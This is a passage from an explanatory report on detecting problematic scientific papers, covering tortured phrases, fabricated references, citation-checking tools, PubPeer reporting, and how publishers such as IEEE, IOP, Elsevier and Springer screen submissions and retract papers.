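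Even so, such patterns are evidence about the journal, not about any one paper. Authors don't control how fast an editor works, and a sound paper in the same special issue would have the same dates. The journal accepted at least one paper in 19 days in the earlier period, and one 2021 paper took more than three years. About a fifth of the abstracts from papers accepted quickly in 2021 did not score very high on the detector of machine-written text.

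It would be unfair to treat an author's address as a sign of misconduct. Of the 404 papers accepted in under 30 days, 394 had authors at institutions in mainland China, compared with 58 of the 615 that took more than 40 days. This suggests that the journal handled some submissions differently, perhaps because particular guest editors recruited them.

In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac examined an engineering conference held in Ethiopia in January 2024. They found nonsensical text in 260 of its 324 papers, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. Publication in such a conference is a strong reason to suspect a paper, but they reported no such text in the other 64.

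Journal records are useful for choosing which papers to read first. They can also justify asking the publisher to investigate, since only the publisher can see the reviewers' reports.

### Innocent explanations

**Writing in a second language.** Besançon, who is not a native English speaker, argues that second-language authors may write awkward sentences but usually know the terms of their own field. Cabanac and colleagues similarly argue that authors who cite papers using the standard term would be unlikely to switch to a tortured version of it. Someone checking a flagged paper should therefore disregard clumsy grammar and give considerable weight to mangled technical terms.

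**Translation.** The argument is weaker if software did the translating, because an author who can't judge the English may not notice that a term has changed. Machine translation is a good explanation if the author can produce the original draft, the draft has the correct term in the other language, and the translation software turns that term into the tortured phrase. Springer Nature's research-integrity director told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have shown that a translation tool or something similar caused invalid references, and that the rest of their paper was reliable.

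An author's explanation for suspect references may not hold up when checked. Retraction Watch reported in March 2026 that a librarian had searched for all 14 references in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* and found that 12 did not exist. The author said the references had been submitted in error and supplied a new list, which contained more non-existent works, and then a third list with real ones. The third list shows that relevant literature exists, but not that the author used it to write the paper.

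**Unusual but valid terms.** Cabanac notes that some phrases are acceptable in one field and nonsense in another. An assessor from outside the field can search for the phrase in the field's established journals, preferably in articles from before 2010, or ask someone who works in the field. Clausse and colleagues found 32 problem documents in the humanities and social sciences but, out of caution, had posted PubPeer comments on only four, each of which contained at least four different mismatched abbreviations.

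**Papers about tortured phrases.** These are easy to clear, because a reader sees at once that the author is quoting.

If just one in twenty of the roughly 20,000 papers on the screener's tortured list were sound, about 1,000 groups of authors would be wrongly suspected.

### Deciding and reporting on PubPeer

An assessor can call a paper problematic even if it has fewer than the five phrases the screener normally requires. Swart and colleagues count such papers along with the others. The best grounds are evidence anyone can verify, such as a source text, a borrowed figure or a reference that can't be found. If the only evidence is one odd phrase, it is better to leave the question open.

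A PubPeer comment should give readers enough detail to repeat the check. For the logistics paper, it could quote "arbitrary timberland" and the expansion of UPS, set the five percentages beside those in the cited abstract, and ask the authors to explain. Accusing them of running a spinner would go beyond what these facts show and give them an easy point to dispute.

Cabanac and colleagues posted a comment on each of the papers they described. They write that they wanted to prompt an investigation, not to blame individual authors. On 17 June 2021, before they posted these comments, none of the 1,078 articles they had collected had a comment on PubPeer. They also left the suspect papers out of their reference list to avoid giving them citations.

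The screener then links its entry to the comment so that the next reader doesn't have to start again. Authors can reply on PubPeer, though Cabanac reports that some replies were vulgar and contained no acceptable explanation. Besançon, who has reported a few hundred papers, suspects that some complaints about his own work were retaliation for raising concerns about research ethics. The risk of retaliation may explain why many people comment under pseudonyms.

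### Invented references as a separate check

A paper with invented references can contain no tortured phrases and can still be a genuine study. In a 2026 audit of the biomedical literature, which *The Lancet* published, most of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two, according to Fortune (2026). Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary of his own and checked every reference, but the journal's editor still found one that didn't exist.

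Fabricated references are convincing because their parts are often real. Naddaf and Quill show one that names three psychologists who have published together and gives a plausible title, volume and page range. Its DOI begins like those of the journal's real articles but does not resolve. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference to a 2023 paper by several prominent researchers who had published nothing together that year.

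A reference's supposed author can tell fastest whether it is real. Guillaume Cabanac got a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognize the cited work. It was a garbled reference to his preprint on tortured phrases, with *Nature* listed as the journal. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an editor who wrote to Sarah Richardson, a professor, telling her that a reference had falsely cited her.

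**Automated checkers** extract the references from a PDF, split each into title, authors, year and so on, and look for a matching record in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand, of which 33 were problematic. Precision and recall follow from their counts:

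| Tool | Problematic references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% |

Flagging every reference would have given a precision of 32 per cent, slightly better than HalRef's. RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. These figures are rough because the references came from only three documents and "problematic" included wrong DOIs as well as invented works. They suggest that a checker is useful for deciding which references to look up first, but Badalova and Mayr warn against treating its output as a final decision.

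*Nature*'s analysis of 2025 publications combined software with manual checks. The company Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers and ran its own tool on them. It then ranked them by the number of serious problems in their references and by how typical these were of AI. To learn what AI errors look like, it had used two models to generate 20,000 artificial papers. *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand:

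| Result of the manual check | Publications |
|---|---|
| At least one invalid reference | 65 |
| References genuine | 22 |
| Unclear | 13 |

Some of the 22 were on the list only because the tool had trouble with a journal's reference format. The unclear ones included citations of regional journals in other languages and mistakes a person could easily have made.

If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the 7 million or so publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 25 per cent either way. It is more likely too low than too high, because the tool also found a few hundred publications that looked less suspicious and that nobody checked by hand, and because smaller publishers have fewer resources to check references.

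Larger audits give very different rates of fabricated references. The *Lancet* audit, as Badalova and Mayr summarize it, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. For 2025 it found one affected paper in 458, which works out at roughly 6 fabricated references per 100,000. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) covers 111 million references and estimates that 146,932 were fabricated in 2025. Its rate for the same biomedical archive is 0.27 per cent, or 270 per 100,000, more than 40 times the *Lancet* audit's rate.

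The methods explain at least part of the gap. The *Lancet* audit checked only references that came with a DOI or PubMed number, so it missed any invented reference without one. The other audit searched databases for every title and subtracted the share of titles that already couldn't be found before chatbots. This method covers more references, but it also counts real works as invented if a chatbot has garbled their titles, and it can't identify which individual references are invented. The true rate is probably between the two estimates.

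**The problem was still growing** in published papers in early 2026, though the trend differs elsewhere. The *Lancet* audit found one affected paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that invented references at the main computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Its authors had to check 464 candidates from several conferences and journals to confirm 30.

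The newest language models almost never invented references in a study that Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague repeated 50 well-known tests of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

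These findings are compatible. Topaz puts the usual delay between submitting a biomedical paper and publishing it at 100 to 200 days, so papers published in early 2026 used models from 2025. If authors switch to the newest models, and these do as well on real manuscripts as in the tests, the number of new cases should fall in 2027. The references already in print will remain, and other authors can copy them.

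### The backlog

Of the 2,088 papers on the screener's list in October 2021, 1,344 were waiting for assessment, and assessors had classed all the other 744 as problematic. The screener's team had presumably removed the papers that assessors cleared, so we can't tell from these figures how often the screener was wrong.

Cabanac reported that 60 people had by then commented on PubPeer about 602 of the flagged papers. He had written 200 PubPeer comments himself. He suggested appointing editors for different subject areas, much as Wikipedia divides up its moderation, so that papers would reach people who know the field.

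The list has grown about tenfold since. Swart and colleagues counted 20,066 papers from 2005 to 2024 that contain tortured phrases, and think many may need reassessment. Nobody seems to have published a current count of those still due for reassessment. The Problematic Paper Screener's *All Problematic Papers Found with the Detectors* page, updated in May 2026, still carries a request for visitors to check papers and report both correct and false matches.

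Fully checking a paper's sources, references and figures takes much longer than reading the matched phrases. At two hours per paper, checking the 20,066 papers would take one person working full time about 24 years.

There also seems to be no published measure of how often two assessors agree. Such a study would be simple, since it only requires two people to judge the same papers independently. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

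κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of papers on which the assessors agree, and c is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people judge 100 flagged papers, and each calls 90 of them problematic. If they agree on 85 problematic papers and 5 genuine ones, p is 0.90. But c is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so κ is only 0.44. Their agreement is high mostly because both call most of the papers problematic. Of the 15 papers that at least one of them calls genuine, they agree on only 5.

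## What publishers do before publication and after a report

Only the publisher can attach a warning to a paper or retract it, since a PubPeer comment leaves the paper unchanged. The publisher could also have stopped the paper earlier, when it was still a manuscript.

### Checks on submissions

Publishers usually run software checks on a new manuscript, such as a search for text it shares with published work. An editor then rejects it or sends it to reviewers. If the journal accepts it, production staff format it for publication. Publishers can check for machine-generated text at the start, which saves reviewers' time, or just before production, as a last safeguard.

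Springer learned in February 2014 that it had published 18 SCIgen papers. By March 2015, according to *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers*, its production workflow included SciDetect, a program that compares a text with samples from SCIgen and similar generators. This check comes after peer review, so a SCIgen paper caught there has already got past the reviewers and is also a reason to look at the conference that accepted it. The announcement does not say how many manuscripts the program had stopped.

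The preprint site arXiv uses text mining to screen submissions, and Cabanac knew of only one SCIgen paper that had got through. The low number is encouraging, but people who want a publication for their CV may rarely have submitted such papers to arXiv.

Spun text needs a different check. IOP Publishing promised in 2022 to run all submissions through software that looks for tortured phrases, according to Editage's *IOP Publishing renounces 350 papers due to systematic and citation manipulation*. The Problematic Paper Screener keeps a list of organizations that publicly acknowledge using it, most of which used it for years before saying so. The list cites integrity-check criteria from the computing society ACM and a job advertisement from Cambridge University Press, both of which mention the screener. For AIP Publishing, EDP Sciences and IEEE, it cites retraction notices, which show that these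 publishers used the screener on published papers but not that they use it to check manuscripts.

Publishers also share some checks. The STM Integrity Hub, run by the publishers' trade association STM, looks for manuscripts submitted to several journals at once, which no publisher could discover alone. PLOS combined it with plagiarism and image checks, audits of contributors' behaviour, and extra screening of the types of study that people most often misuse. HighWire Press' *Integrity at Scale* reports that the share of manuscripts PLOS editors rejected without review rose from 13 to 40 per cent between 2021 and 2025. These percentages don't show how much of the rise came from text checks, or how many of the rejected manuscripts were sound.

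IEEE said in 2023 that its measures "identify almost all papers submitted to us that do not meet our standards", according to Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023). It was responding to an informant who had complained about its conferences and cited a paper with the phrase "arbitrary backwoods" (for "random forest"). By September 2026, the Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* listed 8,815 IEEE papers. If IEEE had stopped 99 per cent of such papers, people would have had to submit about 880,000 of them. IEEE's claim covers every kind of substandard manuscript, so it could still be true overall, but it is hard to believe for spun text.

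### Why it is easier to question a manuscript

An editor who finds "arbitrary timberland" in a manuscript can ask the author what it means. If translation software mangled the term, the author can send the original draft and correct the English, and the matter can stay private. The editor can also reject the manuscript without proving anything, just as editors reject many sound papers every day.

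After a paper is published, the publisher has to justify a public notice about named people. By then, other researchers may have cited the paper, and its authors may have used it to get a job or a degree.

A check before publication can therefore tolerate a much higher error rate than a retraction can. IEEE publishes more than 350,000 conference papers a year, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* (2026). If such a check wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, someone would have to look at about 350 sound papers a year, which would take less than two weeks at ten minutes each. Retracting that many sound papers a year because of the same error rate would be a scandal.

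### Open lists

The screener's lists of fingerprints are public, so readers can see exactly why it flagged a paper, and any publisher can use the lists for free. Small publishers without an integrity department benefit most. Integrity managers at several publishers asked Cabanac and Cyril Labbé how to use their open-source code and whether they would train staff.

The disadvantage of public lists is that a paper mill can download them too. It could search its own manuscripts for the listed phrases and replace each one with the expected phrase, which the list also gives. This would hardly help text-matching software find the source, because restoring "random forest" brings back only two consecutive words of the original.

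So far, few people seem to have taken the trouble to correct the odd phrases. Cabanac thinks the authors either don't notice them or don't bother. But papers that escape detection because someone corrected the phrases aren't counted, so the number of careful cheats is unknown.

A publisher could keep some phrases secret. This would catch people who check their text against the public list, but outsiders couldn't test the secret phrases for false positives, and other publishers would have to discover them separately. Secrecy gains almost nothing for papers already in print, because their authors can't rewrite them and the screener searches the old literature again whenever somebody adds a phrase. An author who removes every listed phrase one year may still leave in a phrase that is added to the list the next year.

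### The SCIgen withdrawals

Labbé's search for SCIgen papers was the first large test of how publishers react. Around 2012 he reported 85 of them to IEEE. An IEEE spokeswoman later told *Nature*, in the article reprinted by Scientific American, that the publisher had removed them immediately and "refined our processes" to keep such papers out. Labbé reported another batch in December 2013, and IEEE removed those in February 2014. At least one, the paper about empathic spreadsheets, came from a 2013 conference, so the refined processes had apparently not stopped it.

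Labbé's list included 16 Springer papers, and Springer later acknowledged 18. Springer said it had contacted the editors and was trying to reach the authors, and it confirmed that the proceedings had been peer reviewed. IEEE would not say whether it had contacted anyone or whether the conferences were supposed to review submissions. The web pages for the papers IEEE had just removed did not explain why they were gone.

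Cabanac and Labbé then checked what had happened to the 243 SCIgen papers that they found by searching for stock sentences. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* gives the outcomes, seven years after *Nature*'s story:

| Outcome by 2021 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Formal retraction | 12 |
| Silent removal | 34 |
| Still available without a warning | 197 |

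Publishers had dealt with 46 of the papers (19 per cent), and about three quarters of those had simply disappeared. The two researchers reported the remaining papers, and Cabanac says ACM, IEEE and Springer retracted the nonsensical ones after a few months.

### What silent removal does

Deleting a nonsense paper can cause problems even if nobody needs its results, because other papers may cite it. A reader who follows one of those citations finds a dead link or an empty page, and can't tell whether the publisher withdrew the work, moved it, or has a technical fault. Today the reader might also suspect that a chatbot invented the reference. An automated reference checker could make the same mistake, and the blame would fall on an author who had cited a paper that existed.

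Publishers are supposed to record a retraction in the metadata they send to Crossref, the registry that issues most DOIs for scholarly articles. Reference managers and databases can use that record to warn anyone who cites the paper. When a publisher silently deletes the page instead, there is no such record, and the citations probably still count towards someone's h-index.

Researchers also lose evidence. They can count the 2014 withdrawals because Labbé kept his own list, but they can no longer read the papers on the publisher's site to study how those conferences chose them.

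A formal notice avoids most of these problems. In January 2023, IOP Publishing retracted a 2020 paper about public art and computers. Its notice, *Retraction* (2023), has its own DOI, names the paper, and explains that it was retracted for nonsensical phrases throughout, "masking overlap with previously published work". It also thanks the unnamed person who reported the paper. Even a clear notice doesn't reach everyone. HighWire Press notes that most papers that cite retracted work don't mention the retraction.

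### Whole issues and whole conferences

A single report of tortured phrases can lead a publisher to hundreds of papers. In the best-known case, Elsevier issued expressions of concern in 2021 over six special issues of the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. An expression of concern warns readers about a paper while the publisher investigates. Cabanac counted at least 400 problematic papers, and Elsevier asked experts to reassess all of them. By September 2026, Elsevier had retracted 388 of the journal's 409 papers on the screener's list.

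Readers of that journal therefore had a warning long before the publisher decided what to do about each paper. An expression of concern can harm a sound paper in the same issue, but the publisher can withdraw the notice.

Elsevier went further with *Materials Today: Proceedings* and withdrew the entire proceedings of a conference. In its notice, quoted by Chemistry World, it cited poor peer review and "serious doubt" about the "veracity of the conference". There is little point in judging papers one at a time if nobody can establish that their conference took place. The researcher James Heathers had found that many of the journal's abstracts read like the output of translation or paraphrasing software, and that many papers had nothing to do with materials science.

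In February 2021, IOP Publishing retracted five computer-generated papers before it had finished investigating who wrote them. A representative said that readers needed to know as soon as possible because the papers plainly didn't describe real research, and that IOP might add details to the retraction notices later (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence*, 2021).

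A year later IOP retracted 350 papers from two conference proceedings at once. Cabanac and colleagues had found tortured phrases in 20 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *The author of a retracted paper learns to be careful* (2022). IOP then investigated and found problems that outsiders could not have seen, including peer review reports with identical content and format. It concluded that there had been "systematic manipulation of the publication process", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). The other 330 papers may have contained no tortured phrases. One author, a computer scientist in Hyderabad, contested the retraction of his paper.

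The nearly 100 conference papers that IOP retracted for tortured phrases in 2026 came from three series. The breakdown that Retraction Watch gave in October adds up to only 80:

| Series | Retractions |
|---|---|
| *Materials Science and Engineering* | 43 |
| *Journal of Physics: Conference Series* | 29 |
| *Earth and Environmental Science* | 8 |

IOP apparently dated the notices 27 August. The paper with "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" appeared in a 2020 volume, so it was in print for about six years before its retraction, five of them after Cabanac and colleagues described the problem. It also predates IOP's promise to screen submissions, so its retraction is not evidence that the new check failed.

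In an earlier notice, from January 2023, IOP wrote that the phrases made the article nearly meaningless, which cast serious doubt on its legitimacy, the author's expertise, or both. In a notice from September 2022, IOP Publishing (2022) also wrote that it had seen no evidence of reliable peer review, and that the authors had not responded to an invitation to show that the work was their own. IOP did not accuse anyone of running a spinner in either notice.

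In 2026, Sage also retracted papers from two journals it had acquired from another company. In July it retracted 43 from the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems*, citing signs of third-party involvement and attempts to manipulate peer review. In August it retracted 34 from a journal on intelligent engineering systems. Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026) reports that the reasons for the August retractions included tortured phrases, citation manipulation and problems with peer review.

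### How a conference becomes a series

A publisher that examines papers one at a time can miss that the same conference will take place again next year. In *Year after year*, Swart and Cabanac (2023) drew attention to computer science conferences that kept publishing papers with tortured phrases. In *How a Tortured Conference Becomes a Series*, Swart, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) confirmed that such papers cluster in certain recurring conferences and examined how people organize these conferences.

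The 2024 edition of a conference on computing and networking, the fifteenth in its series, had 657 flagged papers, the most of any conference in the screener's figures for September 2026.

Swart and colleagues looked at the people behind another IEEE conference, the one in Ethiopia in January 2024 where 260 of 324 papers contained nonsensical text:

| | Organizers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | 34 | 134 |
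| People whose own papers had critical PubPeer comments | 6 | 31 |
| Papers with those comments | 31 | 67 |
| Of these papers, retracted | 21 | 9 |

Eight of the reviewers had several retractions each, and one had three for breaking IEEE's own rules on authorship.

These figures suggest how a conference series can sustain itself. People who have published doubtful papers help to run a conference, accept more such papers, and gain the experience that qualifies them to run the next one. The evidence is incomplete. About three quarters of the reviewers had no such comments, and being named in the proceedings doesn't prove that someone reviewed anything. A PubPeer comment isn't a finding of misconduct, although the 21 retractions among the organizers' papers are stronger evidence of problems.

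By February 2025, a year after the conference, IEEE had attached expressions of concern to only 15 of the 260 papers. Those 15 averaged 4 tortured phrases each, compared with 11 across all 260. All 15 had received comments on PubPeer, so IEEE was probably responding to individual reports rather than searching the proceedings itself.

It has since retracted every paper on the screener's list for that conference. The list now has 418 papers, more than the 324 that Swart and colleagues reported for the whole event. Perhaps their data was missing part of the proceedings.

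### Current retraction rates

Publishers had retracted about 35 per cent of all papers flagged for tortured phrases by 21 September 2026. These ten publishers have the most flagged papers:

| Publisher | Flagged | Retracted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
| Wiley | 1,269 | 511 | 40% |
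| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |
| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |
| IOP Publishing | 438 | 335 | 76% |
| Sage | 399 | 315 | 79% |
| MDPI | 356 | 53 | 15% |

The rates are a rough guide to how publishers behave. The screener takes retractions from Crossref, and some publishers mark a paper as retracted on their own website without updating the Crossref record, so their rates come out too low. Retractions also count whatever the reason, presumably even when the publisher never noticed the phrases. And some flagged papers are sound. The list has 61 entries from *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Disability*, and it seems unlikely that so many of them contain spun text.

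Retraction rates can differ widely within one publisher. Springer Nature has eight journals among the 50 venues with the most flagged papers, and it has retracted 889 of their 1,020 flagged papers, or 87 per cent. For its ten book series and reference works among those 50, the figure is 69 out of 2,523, or less than 3 per cent. Many of these books are conference proceedings. The company may have concentrated on journals, or it may not have updated the metadata for book chapters. The lack of a retraction does not show that anyone has checked a flagged chapter.

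AIP's 12 retractions out of 980 may be followed by more, since its first retraction notices to mention the screener date from December 2025, according to the screener.

### Why it takes so long

Part of the delay comes from the ordinary procedure for a single paper. Somebody has to check the paper, write to the authors, give them time to answer, and agree on a notice. Retraction Watch reports that Cabanac posted his PubPeer comment on the coronary artery paper in March 2025 and Sage retracted it in October. Seven months is a long time for a paper containing "attractive resonance", but it is shorter than the six years for "savvy lattices".

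How quickly a publisher can act also depends on the kind of text. IOP could retract its five computer-generated papers before finishing the investigation because no explanation from the authors could have made the text valid research. A paper with an automatically paraphrased literature survey but possibly genuine results is harder to judge, and Cabanac found that publishers took longer over papers that were only partly nonsense.

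**Authors often don't help.** Some never reply, and the public art paper's author neither agreed nor disagreed with the retraction. A publisher can retract a paper without consent, but it first has to wait long enough to show that it sought consent. Co-authors may also disagree about who wrote the passage.

Legal caution probably explains much of the wording and some of the delay. If a publisher announces that a named researcher plagiarized, it may have to defend the statement. IOP's 2022 wording, that there were "enough indicators to cause serious doubts over the legitimacy of the work", is easier to defend because it doesn't specify who did what.

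IEEE has about 4,765 flagged papers that it has not retracted. A team that completed ten inquiries a week would need more than nine years to get through them, even if nobody flagged any more.

IEEE moved faster in October 2026, when it retracted 1,417 conference papers in one batch, within months of learning about the evidence. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin and colleagues had collected 4,407 advertisements for authorship of conference papers from more than 200 channels on services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Wang Fang (2026) reports in *创纪录的撤稿* that the team found 2,062 IEEE papers whose titles matched the advertisements exactly or almost exactly. A place as first author cost between $43 and $400. IEEE has now retracted 1,622 of the 2,062 papers.

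A publisher can decide whether to retract a paper more easily when its title matches an advertisement than when its text is full of odd synonyms. The title was for sale, and the notices state only that the paper may have been sold, so nobody at IEEE had to work out what the text originally meant. IEEE could presumably handle tortured phrases similarly, by retracting papers that contain many obvious ones and investigating doubtful cases individually.

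Retractions on this scale don't stop new papers from arriving. Abalkina points out that conference papers don't get the same integrity checks as submissions to IEEE's journals. Of the 109 IEEE-sponsored conferences with at least five papers that matched advertisements, 95 took place in India, so the publisher could check conferences there first. In May 2026, IEEE's research integrity manager said it was considering changes to some of its conference policies.
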